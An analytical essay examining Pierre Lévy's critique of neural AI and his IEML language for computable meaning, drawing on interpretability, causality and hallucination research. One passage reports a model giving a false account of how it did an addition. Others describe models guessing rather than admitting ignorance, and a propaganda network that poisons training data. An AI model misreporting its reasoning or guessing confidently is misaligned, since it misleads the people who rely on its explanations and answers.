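# Pierre Lévy's critique of statistical AI and his case for a neuro-symbolic semantic layer

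## Who is Pierre Lévy, and what does he mean by meaning?

Pierre Lévy, born in Tunisia in 1956, is a French philosopher who lives in Canada and writes about collective intelligence, the ability of groups of people to think and create together. Since the 1990s he has also worked on the Information Economy MetaLanguage (IEML), an artificial language that lets a computer work out how concepts relate to one another. He argues that the neural networks behind today's chatbots have no explicit model of what words mean, and that people who build the older kind of AI write its concepts down but have no common language for doing so. He wants to use IEML to join the two kinds of AI.

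Lévy's argument rests on a theory of meaning from twentieth-century linguistics and a view of how human thought differs from animal thought. He came to both ideas through AI.

### From expert systems to IEML

According to a biographical note from the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Brazil, Lévy worked on the history of cybernetics and AI at a research centre of the École polytechnique in France from 1983 to 1986. He then studied expert systems, 1980s programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules, and published an article on them in 1991 and a book of case studies in 1992. He saw these programs as media that, much like a manual, package know-how so that people can use it where no expert is present.

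He also saw how much work these programs took to build. *IEML*, an essay Lévy wrote in about 2022 for the website of his company, INTLEKT Metadata, describes the process. Engineers had to interview specialists at length, then turn their explanations, which were mostly stories and typical cases, into a consistent set of rules that a computer could run. The finished program automated the expert's reasoning, but people still had to do the interviewing and modelling themselves.

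His best-known book, *Collective Intelligence*, came out in 1994, when less than 1% of humanity was online. In INTLEKT's *Artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), Lévy recalls predicting that the internet would become the main medium of communication, and arguing that its best use was to strengthen collective intelligence from the bottom up. He calls the book the first on digital collective intelligence. The term is older. He told Farley and Lollini (2019), in *Collective Intelligence, the Future of Internet and the IEML*, that he thought ethologists had coined it for social animals such as ants and bees. Ants coordinate by leaving traces in a shared environment, and Lévy thinks people online do much the same. Every like, tag or purchase changes the relations between data that other people will encounter. Hardly anyone can see the combined effect, so he wants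 a "reflexive" collective intelligence, in which people can see what they are doing together.

Lévy directed the Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence at the University of Ottawa from 2002 to 2016, according to the CV on the INTLEKT site. Lévy (2011) set out the philosophy behind IEML in *The Semantic Sphere 1*. In September 2022 he gave a keynote on the project in Windsor, England, to IJCLR, a conference on learning and reasoning, and the workshop on neural-symbolic AI held with it. The text of the keynote, INTLEKT's *Semantic Computing with IEML*, reports that after more than twenty-five years of work IEML was finished and had its own editing software.

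Lévy's tone toward AI has warmed a good deal since 2015, but his aim has remained to augment people, not to build a thinking machine. In 2015, in Vice's *How the Internet's Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI*, he called collective intelligence "the opposite of artificial intelligence". His blog now describes his company's mission as reconciling the two. The 2022 essay places him in a line of computing pioneers, including Vannevar Bush and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted machines to extend human thought and had little interest in copying it. In 2026, in *Reading the Present*, he called a chatbot that remembers its user an "artificial person", but described it as a function with no inner existence.

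Despite this aim, Lévy also makes engineering claims about what machines can do, and evidence can count against them. In the same 2022 essay, he says that IEML solves the main problem holding AI back, and he finds it surprising that anyone hoped to reach general artificial intelligence without a computable model of language.

### Two kinds of AI

Statistical AI learns from examples. In Lévy's illustration, developers give an algorithm millions of pictures labelled "duck" but no definition of a duck, and after training it can correctly label ducks in new pictures. Machine translation learns similarly, from texts paired with their translations. The leading form of statistical AI is the neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural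 networks that calculate which word is likely to come next.

Symbolic AI works on concepts and rules that people have written out. A program given the statements "every oak is a tree" and "every tree is a plant" can conclude that every oak is a plant and list the two statements it used. Lévy compares the statistical method to induction (reasoning from cases to a general pattern) and the symbolic method to deduction. Both methods of AI date from the middle of the last century.

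Two products of symbolic AI matter for Lévy's argument, ontologies and knowledge graphs. An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in some domain and the relations between them. For the company in Lévy's database example, an ontology would contain the concepts "employee", "address" and "salary", and would state that an employee lives at an address and receives a salary. A knowledge graph uses such relations to link particular things. It would have a node for an employee called Tremblay, with one link to 33 Boulevard René Lévesque and another to a salary of $65,000. Wikidata, the open database that people and machines can both read, is a very large knowledge graph. Lévy's 2023 INTLEKT essay treats ontologies, knowledge graphs, classifications and even collections of tags as different names for one thing, a set of explicit concepts with explicit relations between them.

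Neuro-symbolic AI combines a neural network with explicit symbols or rules. Lévy thinks the benefits are obvious, since the network can recognise patterns and the symbolic part can supply concepts and reasons. But he doesn't think coupling them is enough, because in his view neither half has what a shared language gives people.

### Three kinds of semantics

The keynote divides semantics, the study of meaning, into three aspects that operate together whenever somebody speaks.

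- **Linguistic semantics** concerns the relations between words or concepts inside a language. "Oaks are trees" is an example. It places one concept under another, and a person can accept it without having any particular oak in mind.
- **Referential semantics** concerns the relation between words and the things they refer to. "That tree in the yard is an oak" points at something, and it is true or false depending on what is growing in the yard.
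- **Pragmatic semantics** concerns the effect of speech on a social situation. Say the sentence about the yard to a neighbour who has just started up a chainsaw, and it may work as a plea to stop. (The neighbour is an illustration added here; Lévy's own examples cover only the first two kinds.)

Lévy likens linguistic meaning to an ordinary dictionary, which explains words using other words, and referential meaning to an encyclopedia, which describes individual people, places and events. Proper nouns have only referential meaning. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Lévy holds that "Tokyo" refers to a city without expressing any general concept. The same distinction applies to the company database, where the link between "salary" and $65,000 is referential and the link between "salary" and "employee" is linguistic.

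Lévy builds on linguistic semantics. In the keynote, he calls it "obviously" the basis of the other two, and he gives this as his reason for designing a language in which linguistic meaning is computable. The claim has some merit, since nobody can check whether a tree is an oak without knowing what "oak" means.

This is less obvious than he suggests. Dictionary definitions are circular, so a person who knew none of the words could follow them forever without learning what any of them referred to. Some words have to be connected to things directly, for example by pointing at a tree. Philosophers call the question of how symbols get this connection the symbol grounding problem. Lévy comes closest to answering it in INTLEKT's *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he insists that human symbols stay rooted in an animal's experience of the world. That may well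 be right about people, but a database has no such experience, so something else must tie its categories to the data. In Lévy's design, neural networks and human modellers do this.

### "I paint the small room blue"

The 2025 essay illustrates linguistic semantics with the sentence "I paint the small room blue." A listener first matches the sound of each word to a concept, then arranges the concepts in a syntactic tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. "Paint" is the root, and its three branches are "I" (the subject), "the small room" (the object) and "blue" (the complement of manner, which describes how the painting turns out).

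Lévy says a listener needs to know the alternatives to each word as well as the tree. To understand "I", the listener must know that the speaker chose the first person over the second and the third. "Blue" is a selection from the colours, so part of its meaning is that the room will not be yellow, red or green. "Small" makes sense only in relation to words like "big", "long" and "narrow". Linguists call such a set of alternatives a paradigm. Each word in the sentence therefore has a place in both the tree and a paradigm.

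The alternatives also constrain each other. INTLEKT's *IEML Paradigms* gives the example "I eat a cake". A radish or a chicken could replace the cake, but a locomotive or a nightmare could not, because the verb limits what its object can be. Some paradigms belong more to a particular practice than to the language at large. INTLEKT's *Semantics, artificial intelligence and collective intelligence* gives the example of a diner who chooses the vegetarian menu. "Vegetarian" contrasts with both "meaty" and "vegan", so somebody who had never heard of vegans would understand the choice slightly differently.

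The journal article *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Lévy, 2025) uses a variant of the painted room example and adds definition to the account. Speakers know what each word means through other words, how grammar combines the words, and which others could have stood in each place. All of this comes with the language, so nobody has to specify the relation between "blue" and "red" before talking about decorating. The builder of an ontology usually has to specify such relations one at a time.

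Lévy draws his evidence here from structural linguistics, the tradition of Ferdinand de Saussure and Roman Jakobson. He offers no experiments on how listeners process sentences, and he says the steps happen almost at once and without awareness. The example is best read as a description of what a competent speaker knows, which is enough for his argument.

Lévy thinks a real listener does more to understand the sentence, imagining a person behind the words and fitting the remark into the history of a relationship. The sentence usually refers to an actual room, and it may stir up feelings and memories. His 2025 essay has five threads of meaning: conceptual, narrative, social, referential and emotional. His 2022 keynote had three, with no separate one for emotion. Only the conceptual and narrative threads, which cover the concepts, the tree and the alternatives, correspond to the linguistic semantics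 he designed IEML to compute. So even if IEML works perfectly, it captures only part of what Lévy means by meaning.

### Concepts before words

Lévy argues that animals have concepts. In his account, nervous systems evolved to guide movement by linking what an animal senses to what it does. Over time this link grew to include maps of a territory, memory and some anticipation of the future. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it hid its nuts. Animals also recognise prey, predators and mates and treat each accordingly. He argues that they can do this only because their neural circuits encode general patterns of interaction, and that these patterns are concepts. Animals can even signal some of them, such as "predator approaching", but the signals are few and inherited, and they refer only to the present situation.

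Humans add the symbol, which the journal article defines as a conventional translation of a concept into something the senses can pick up, such as a spoken word. Once a concept has an outward form, people can examine it and combine it with others, nesting phrases within phrases, to describe last week's hunt or an animal that never existed. They can also share it with somebody else, who may improve it, and this is how Lévy explains the move from individual minds to collective intelligence. Writing and printing extend the process by letting symbols outlast the people who made them.

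Lévy doesn't use "concept" consistently. In the 2022 essay he treats "concept" and "category" as synonyms. In the journal article, published in January 2025, he says that neural AI can correctly "conceptualize" images and texts it has never encountered, but in the INTLEKT essay that November he denies that AI can conceptualize at all. No single definition of "concept" makes these statements consistent. If a concept is just a category, a network that correctly labels unfamiliar ducks would seem to have one. To deny that it does, Lévy needs a richer definition that involves consciousness or purpose, and the November essay lists both among the things AI lacks. But then the dispute is partly about consciousness, and a better code for concepts would not settle it.

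### Why language and not the brain alone

In his 2022 essay, Lévy rejects the common assumption that, because intelligence resides in the brain, the way to reproduce it is to imitate neurons. He points out that gnats and whales also have brains, and AI isn't trying to simulate a gnat. Brain size doesn't explain the difference either, since elephants have larger brains than humans, and mice have larger ones relative to their bodies. He attributes the difference to language, which he considers unique to humans and locates mainly in Broca's and Wernicke's areas. The anatomy is less certain than he suggests, since researchers have described counterparts of these areas in other primates, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that language shapes human perception, memory and social skill, so a model of intelligence that omits language omits what distinguishes human intelligence.

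The other half of the argument concerns groups. Specialists in different fields can come to understand each other through enough conversation, and may even teach each other something. Lévy asks what would let AI systems do the same. Symbolic AI falls short, he argues, because its ontologies define each concept separately, by a unique web identifier, "as if all words were proper nouns". In his terms, they have referential semantics but need linguistic semantics. He argues that this is why Wikidata, the website vocabulary schema.org and the museum standard CIDOC-CRM can share file formats without sharing concepts. He concludes that the biggest obstacle for AI is the lack of a shared language whose meanings a machine can compute.

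The comparison with animals is not enough to support that conclusion. Even if language is what makes human intelligence special, engineers could either write an explicit model of it, as Lévy proposes, or train a neural network on so much ordinary language that it learns the trees and the alternatives by itself. Lévy rejected the second approach because, he argued, natural languages are ambiguous and machines cannot use context to resolve the ambiguity. He made this argument in the 2022 essay and repeated it in the January 2025 journal article, and much of the case for IEML depends on whether it is right.

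## What does Lévy say statistical AI lacks, and do the charges still hold?

Lévy's argument that machines cannot use context is part of a broader case against statistical AI. He lists six problems with statistical AI in an essay published through INTLEKT on 18 January 2022, before he turns to semantics, and treats all six as limits of the method. He has since dropped some of them, usually without saying so, and newer models have overcome others.

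### The six charges

Statistical AI saves less time and expertise than its developers had hoped. Poor training data lead to biased and mistaken systems, so developers have to put more skilled work into selecting and labelling examples. Lévy illustrates the original hope with a joke, which he credits to a Google engineer, that machine translation improves every time the company fires a linguist. The joke is usually attributed to Frederick Jelinek of IBM, who was talking about speech recognition.

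Lévy's second charge is that machine learning cannot tell a cause from an effect, because it only matches sets of data through correlations. If A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, some unmeasured C may cause both, or it may be chance. The distinction between cause and effect matters once people act on the results, because an action works only if it changes a cause. He adds that the people who choose the data often have a causal theory in mind, and that nobody can criticise or improve a theory that stays implicit.

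Lévy also criticises statistical AI for being opaque. Training makes millions of small adjustments to connections across many layers, and nobody can translate the result into reasons a person would recognise. He finds this worrying in finance, law, medicine, driving and war.

The other three charges are closely related. Lévy says that networks fail to generalise beyond their training data. People, he argues, can learn from a few examples, while a machine needs millions and still learns only a kind of reflex. He also says that networks have no access to meaning, and compares a translation program to a mechanical parrot that can learn to translate texts without learning anything from them. Finally, he says that networks cannot accumulate knowledge or pass it on, so developers often have to start each project from scratch. He makes a partial exception for BERT, a language model that Google trained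 on general text and that others could then specialise.

Lévy's three charges all assume that neural networks have no concepts. If networks form something that functions as a concept, all three charges weaken.

### A text revised after ChatGPT

INTLEKT's online essay discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, so Lévy must have revised the essay at least ten months after the date it carries. The Portuguese translation, which the São Paulo journal *Matrizes* published in early 2022, preserves an earlier version. That version makes the same six charges but introduces them with a different passage.

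In the Portuguese version, that passage is titled "Diminishing Returns". Lévy says there that progress in neural networks seems to have stopped in the last few years, and that even a marginal improvement now takes several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He concludes that it is time for a change of paradigm. In the online version, he replaces this with a passage on the "triumph" of generative AI. He calls ChatGPT and the new image generators remarkable advances, but points to their errors in logic and elementary arithmetic as signs that ChatGPT doesn't really understand what it is told. He now says that more data and computing power do not seem able to fix the underlying problem.

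Lévy first offered the six charges to explain why progress had stalled, and he kept them almost word for word after it resumed. The renewed progress doesn't refute them, since a system can improve a great deal and still lack something. But the stall was his main evidence that the faults were holding the field back, and he didn't replace it with equally strong evidence.

### From mechanical parrot to "artificial person"

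By October 2023 Lévy had given up the charge about generalisation. In an essay for INTLEKT that month, he wrote that networks abstract structures from their data instead of recording everything, and can therefore correctly categorise images, texts and music they have never encountered. He still considered them unreliable, arguing that they repeat common opinion, make all kinds of errors because they are probabilistic, and cannot justify their results. He also worried about a vicious circle in which models train on the output of other models.

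A month later, Lévy gave his clearest test for understanding in INTLEKT's *Towards Reasonable Agents* (2023), a plan for a version of ChatGPT equipped with IEML. He says an AI will understand a sentence when it can turn a string of characters into a network of concepts that define one another, as dictionary entries do. In his view, neural models could at first handle only "sensory forms or aggregates of signifiers". (A signifier is the sound or spelling of a word, and the signified is the concept it stands for.) His definition of understanding is useful because it doesn't mention consciousness, so an experiment could show that a machine meets it.

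Lévy's next statement, a May 2024 talk to a conference on knowledge graphs, was harsher. In the text of the talk, INTLEKT's *Knowledge Representation and Semantic Interoperability with IEML* (2024), he denies that neural models can organise a world or keep track of an object as it changes. He says they have no understanding of time, causality, space or geometry because they work statistically. In the January 2025 journal article, he puts this denial directly after the claim that networks correctly conceptualise forms they have never met. He supports the denial with two books from before ChatGPT: Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* and Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's *Rebooting AI*.

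Lévy also weakens his own case in the talk when he says that animals grasp time, space and causality "just with their neurons", without any symbols. If so, a system can grasp causes without an explicit language, and the lack of one cannot be what stops artificial networks from doing so. They might need a body, better training or a different design, none of which IEML would supply.

Lévy concedes more in his 2025 essays for general readers. In a June interview, *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?*, Lévy (2025) compares today's AI with the expert systems he studied in the 1980s. He says the crowds who write on the web now fill the role of the expert, and neural networks fill the role of the engineer who codified the expert's knowledge. In 2022 he had said that nobody could automate that engineer's work.

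Lévy goes further in his November 2025 essay for INTLEKT. He says that only signifiers exist for a machine, which has no concepts, stories or emotions, but that with enough data and computing power, models capture the relationship between the form of a text and the layers of meaning a reader finds in it. They can take several pages into account at once, and this context refines the meanings of words beyond what a dictionary could offer. Ten months earlier, he had written in his journal article that AI could not rely on natural language because machines could not use context, and he doesn't mention the change in the essay.

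His 2026 descriptions of AI are warmer still. In *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (January 2026), Lévy called generative AI a statistical compression of the digital memory it was trained on. In May, INTLEKT's *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition* (2026) introduced the "artificial person". Lévy uses this term for a model as one user meets it, together with its instructions, its access to documents and the web, and its memory of past conversations. He calls it a person partly because it can take part in dialogue, with its roles of "I", "you" and "she". He says it has mastered grammatical structures, paradigms and the finest nuances of prepositions and conjunctions, and can work out what a pronoun refers to.

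This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 essay, in which he called the lack of a common computable language the main obstacle to AI. He said then that a listener needs trees and paradigms to understand "I paint the small room blue", and he now says that the artificial person has mastered grammar and paradigms. He also says that the digital world needed a "properly linguistic" layer, beyond a merely "logico-semantic" one, to be complete, and that the artificial person provides this layer, a role he gave to IEML in 2022.

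The two views are compatible only if the 2022 claim becomes narrower. A language model's knowledge of English is spread over billions of numerical connections. Nobody can inspect them to see how the model relates "salary" to "employee", or correct that one relation by hand. Lévy can still say that AI lacks an *explicit* language, which people can inspect and which gives every system the same definitions. That lack may be a good reason to want IEML for transparency and coordination, but it no longer explains why machines are less capable than people.

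Lévy has not made this narrower argument himself. He does not mention IEML in any of the nine English essays he posted on his blog from June 2025 into 2026. He comes close in the November 2025 essay, where he describes himself as one of the "ontologists" whose labels and knowledge graphs correct the purely probabilistic side of AI. He wrote several of these essays for teachers and humanities students, who may have little use for a metadata language, so his silence is weak evidence that he has lost faith in IEML. Still, his explanations of how AI comes to produce meaningful text now leave out IEML, his own invention, which he once said AI needed in order to advance.

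### Do networks have concepts?

The charge about generalisation was already doubtful in 2022. Lévy's essay mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). The paper showed that the trained model could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions. Lévy is right that training takes vastly more text than a child hears. But his claim that a network stays within the examples it was given can no longer be defended, now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

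The best evidence on the charge about meaning comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. Researchers look for "features", patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable thing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and oppositeness that were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the "opposite" feature with one for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" instead.

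This result bears on Lévy's theory that a word gets part of its meaning from its alternatives. The model evidently represents the relation between "small" and its opposite separately from the words of any one language. Brinkmann, Wendler, Bartelt and colleagues (2025) similarly found that two open models each use the same features for number, gender and tense across many languages, and they could change the models' translations by altering those features.

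The Anthropic team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they worked with a simplified copy of the network that doesn't match the original exactly. People also name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature labelled "smallness" may respond to something broader or narrower than the English word suggests. Even so, the claim that models handle only words is no longer credible. Models have internal states that represent something common to "small", "petit" and "小" and that help produce the answer. By Lévy's 2023 definition, that is at least a good part of linguistic understanding.

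### Causes, time and space

The evidence on causality is more mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly Lévy's charge. They told seventeen models which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. The models did little better than chance. Extra training helped, but the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

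Later models did better on a different test. Dettki, Lake, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave people and four language models problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect, and asked how likely one event was given the others. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were often closer to the correct probabilities than the people were. Both models date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

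In these tests the researchers stated the problem in words. Discovering a cause from raw observations is harder, for people as well as neural networks, because correlations alone usually fit several causal explanations. Scientists choose between them by using background knowledge or running an experiment. A language model gets some background knowledge from its training text, where people state that smoking causes cancer. An AI agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is performing a simple experiment. Lévy's flat claim that neural AI cannot distinguish cause from effect is therefore out of date. His 2022 argument that people should write down their causal assumptions, so that others can dispute them, still holds.

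Lévy's 2024 denial that models have any grasp of space or time was too strong when he made it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) had already recovered the rough coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models. This shows that the models contain the information in an orderly form, but not how much they use it. A map of cities is also very different from an animal's sense of its surroundings.

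### Opacity, knowledge and data

Opacity remains a serious problem, as the Anthropic study shows. The researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model falsely described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lévy's complaint that models cannot justify their results needs only a small correction. Models readily produce justifications, but users cannot assume that these describe how the model reached its answer. Interpretability methods may eventually solve this problem, but at present they take expert work and leave most prompts unexplained.

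The charge about accumulating knowledge now holds only in part. Developers no longer start from scratch, because one general model serves thousands of purposes, and models can consult the web, databases and their own notes. But it is still difficult to inspect what a model learned in training, or to change one fact without disturbing others. Two companies cannot merge what their models learned the way they could merge two well-matched databases, although the models can exchange text in English. So an explicit shared store of knowledge would still add something, even if AI can advance without one.

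Lévy's concern about training data has grown and shifted from careless labelling to deliberate poisoning. In a December 2025 talk, he described the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, more than 150 websites that publish about 3.6 million articles a year, almost entirely automatically. Few people read them, and he says their purpose is to get into the training data of AI models. He also says in the talk that AI produces fake news in 45% of cases, citing a BBC investigation, but this misstates the result. The study, which the BBC ran with the European Broadcasting Union, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers about the news, most often poor sourcing. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems.

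### Do errors follow from probability?

Since 2023, Lévy has argued that neural AI makes errors mainly because it is probabilistic. In his May 2026 essay for INTLEKT, he says this makes errors of fact and reasoning inevitable.

This charge has some merit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model trained only to imitate its text will get some facts wrong. Its example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could say "I don't know" instead, but the paper argues that hallucinations persist largely because most tests score that response no better than a wrong answer, so developers end up training their models to guess.

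Recent measurements support the second half of this argument. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

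These figures don't show how many of a model's answers are wrong overall. A model that knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on half of the rest makes 10 errors. A model that knows only 40 and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest makes 12, even though its rate is much lower. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

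All four systems are neural and probabilistic, though, and one guesses about fifteen times as often as another, so the difference must come from how the companies trained and configured them. Estimating probabilities may even help, since a system that can tell a likely answer from an unlikely one has some basis for declining to answer. Lévy's modest claim that the error rate will not reach zero still holds, and his advice to check what a chatbot says is sound. But it does not follow that neural models must be unreliable, or that only explicit symbols could make them reliable.

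### What no test can settle

Some of Lévy's charges are about experience. INTLEKT's *A meditation on consciousness* (2025) says that language models have no body, and therefore feel no pleasure or pain and have no sensations of colour or smell. Lévy also denies that they have intentionality, a mind's directedness towards what it thinks about. He doubts that they have any intuition of concepts beyond correlating tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The research on features is evidence against this doubt if "concept" means a working part of the system. But if Lévy means that a concept must be present to a mind, no feature or test score could show that it is.

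His position on consciousness is less settled than these denials suggest. In the same essay he speculates that every self-organising thing has some degree of self-awareness, and that a "spark of subjectivity" may arise wherever a physical process carries out a logical instruction. Four months later he flatly denied that AI has any consciousness. In May 2026 he doubted that the artificial person has an inner life but proposed suspending judgment, arguing that nobody can verify this by observation. This last view seems the most defensible.

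None of this helps the case for IEML. In the journal article, Lévy explains that all computation works on signifiers without using their meanings, which is why a person can multiply large numbers by following a routine. A computer processing IEML would also follow a routine, so if a language model fails to understand because it handles only signifiers, the computer fails for the same reason.

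## How would IEML join neural networks to knowledge graphs?

IEML could give people and programs a common set of concepts, even if it cannot make a computer understand anything. Lévy thinks today's knowledge graphs lack such a set, and that connecting them to neural networks would not supply one.

### Why coupling is not enough

In the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by programs, each concept in an ontology has its own web identifier (URI), and the ontology's builder has to state the relations between concepts one by one. In his May 2024 talk for INTLEKT, Lévy says this takes a lot of expensive specialist time, and that neither concepts nor relations carry over from one ontology to the next. In a 2021 essay for INTLEKT, he gives the example of disaster management, where services that urgently need to exchange information classify it in incompatible ways, even within one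 country.

Lévy thinks a single ontology for everybody would not help. The 2022 INTLEKT essay says that such ontologies grow too large to maintain and erase differences of viewpoint. Coupling neural networks to knowledge graphs doesn't help either, because both have the same fault: neural networks have trouble passing on what they learn, and knowledge graphs serve the particular purposes of their authors. He would therefore improve the symbolic half first. The 2021 essay compares this to the invention of positional numerals with a zero, which made arithmetic much easier than with Roman numerals even though people's brains had not changed.

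Lévy overstates how isolated the concepts in Semantic Web ontologies are. OWL, the standard language for writing these ontologies, lets a builder define a parent as a person who has a child, and two ontologies can share a URI or declare two URIs equivalent. But someone still has to write each definition and find each match. The case for IEML depends on whether it can supply these relations with less work.

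### From six symbols to 3,000 words

IEML starts with six symbols. One stands for emptiness, and two form a pair, virtual (abstract or potential) and actual (concrete). The other three are sign, being and thing. A sign means something to somebody, a being interprets the sign, and a thing is what the sign is about. The 2022 keynote published by INTLEKT explains how Lévy builds every word from these six symbols.

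The main operation, which he calls multiplication, puts symbols into three slots named substance, attribute and mode. Their order affects the meaning. Sign followed by being gives "language", because signs help beings communicate, while being followed by sign gives "society", because people gather around shared symbols such as flags and laws. Emptiness fills any unused slot. The other operation, addition, lists alternatives.

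The five symbols other than emptiness can pair up in 25 ways, and each pair has a lower-case letter. Nine letters combine sign, being and thing with one another. Six more combine virtual or actual with those three, and stand for knowing, wanting, being able, saying, committing and doing. The letter *a*, for example, combines actual and being and stands for committing.

Lévy makes words for social roles by multiplying the first nine letters by *a*. He writes this as (s+b+t+k+m+n+d+f+l) × a × E, where E is emptiness. Each of the nine letters fills the first slot in turn, while the other two slots stay fixed.

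| Letter | Built from | Basic concept | Social role with *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | sign, sign | reflection | interpreter |
| b | sign, being | language | storyteller |
| t | sign, thing | memory | scribe |
| k | being, sign | society | chief |
| m | being, being | emotion | parent |
| n | being, thing | world | judge |
| d | thing, sign | truth | researcher |
| f | thing, being | life | healer |
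| l | thing, thing | space | guardian |

These nine roles form a small paradigm. Another formula multiplies them by themselves to give 81 more roles. A paradigm for the sciences has 392 words, and all its words about history begin with *t*, the letter for memory. The dictionary has about 3,000 words in 120 paradigms, on subjects from body parts to calendar units. Each word belongs to only one paradigm.

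The algebra determines a word's place in its table but not its meaning, which Lévy chose. Nothing about "world" and "commitment" forces the result to be a judge rather than, say, a farmer, and many people would have put the judge under truth. Lévy defends his choices in INTLEKT's *The Linguistic Roots of IEML*, arguing that all languages are conventional, so anyone is free to build one whose meanings follow its spelling by convention. That is a fair reply, but it requires every user to accept his conventions.

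### Do the words connect to anything?

Breaking a word down into IEML's six basic symbols doesn't connect it to the world, so IEML still has the problem that Stevan Harnad described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Its definitions eventually stop, unlike a dictionary's, but they stop at ideas like "virtual" and "being", which nobody can point to.

In practice, the meanings of IEML words come from French and English. Lévy's team provides a database of translations on IEMLdev, the account where it publishes its software, and describes the database as normative for interpreting IEML expressions, so a person finds out what a word means by reading its translation.

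The best reply uses Harnad's own theory, though Lévy doesn't make it. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, an exchange with a chatbot, Harnad accepts that people can learn new categories from definitions if they have already connected enough of the defining words to experience. He calls language models ungrounded tools for a grounded user, like dictionaries. IEML could be another such tool. Its users already know what a healer is, and they need the code only to fix the concept's position relative to other concepts.

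This works for Lévy's aim of augmenting people, but it leaves the machine's own symbols ungrounded. A neural network that attached IEML labels to photographs would connect some words to images, but Harnad says in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that grounding requires the ability to both sense things and act on them, indistinguishably from a human.

### Sentences, and many links at once

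Most concepts are not in the dictionary, so users build them as sentences. An IEML sentence has nine roles: root (usually the verb), initiator (the subject), interactant (the object), recipient, cause, time, place, intention and manner. INTLEKT's *Sentences* gives the example of a mother telling her child a story from a book before sleep. Storytelling is the root, the mother is the initiator and the child is the recipient. The book goes under cause, as an instrument, and "before sleep" goes under time. Grammatical markers add tense, number, prepositions and words like "and" or "because".

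A sentence can also be a template. In a mental health ontology that Lévy showed in the keynote, one role is fixed as "symptoms related to perception", a second varies over kinds of perception problem, and a third varies over the senses affected. The editor produces a table of every combination, so five problems and five senses, for example, would give 25 concepts from one sentence.

Users define links between concepts in a similar way. A user writes a sentence such as "A is the contrary of B", then a function that specifies which concepts may stand for A and B and what their spelling must have in common. The keynote's function links "to the right" with "to the left", and because the paradigms are regular, the same function creates other links. In a simple example based on the social roles (not one of Lévy's), a rule could link every word made of a letter plus *a* to the concept for that letter,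 with the relation "works with". This would create nine links, including interpreter to reflection, scribe to memory and healer to life. The links would also let a program solve the analogy "scribe is to memory as healer is to what?"

The public parser can also use spelling to estimate how close two expressions are. In the example from IEMLdev, the IEML expressions for "to go up" and "to go down" differ by one letter. But they are opposites, so this kind of closeness means that two expressions belong to the same paradigm, and users still need named links to say how the concepts relate.

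Lévy says in the 2022 essay that these automatic links save more time than people spend coding their categories in IEML, but he gives no measurements. The saving should be large in a domain that fits easily into tables, like symptoms and senses, and small in one full of exceptions. Ordinary knowledge-graph software can also generate links by rule, so a fair test would compare IEML with that software, not with typing every link by hand.

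### What the algebra can and cannot establish

These computations all concern relations between concepts. IEMLdev notes in its Python package description that a word cannot be true or false, and that only a sentence used to describe something can. A program can work out from the spelling of the IEML word for "healer" that the concept belongs with life, but it needs data to find out whether Tremblay is a healer.

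Lévy describes IEML's algebra as a non-commutative ring. A ring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey some of the laws of whole numbers, and "non-commutative" means that the order of multiplication matters, as it does for "language" and "society". In the keynote he reports a proof for words but calls the claim a conjecture for sentences, while *Sentences* makes the latter claim without this caution. The standard definition of a ring also requires subtraction and a multiplication that takes two elements at a time. IEML's multiplication takes three for a word and nine for a sentence, and Lévy doesn't explain in the keynote what subtracting a word such as "scribe" would mean. The editor needs only clear rules for combining symbols, so it can work even if the algebra isn't a ring.

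The 2022 essay also calls IEML "a regular language in the sense established by Chomsky". A language is regular in this sense if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check whether any string belongs to it. But an IEML sentence is enclosed in parentheses, and eight of its nine roles can hold another sentence, which can hold another in turn. A program that checks the whole sentence has to track how many parentheses are still open. If sentences can nest to any depth, that number has no limit and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot track it, so the language is not regular.

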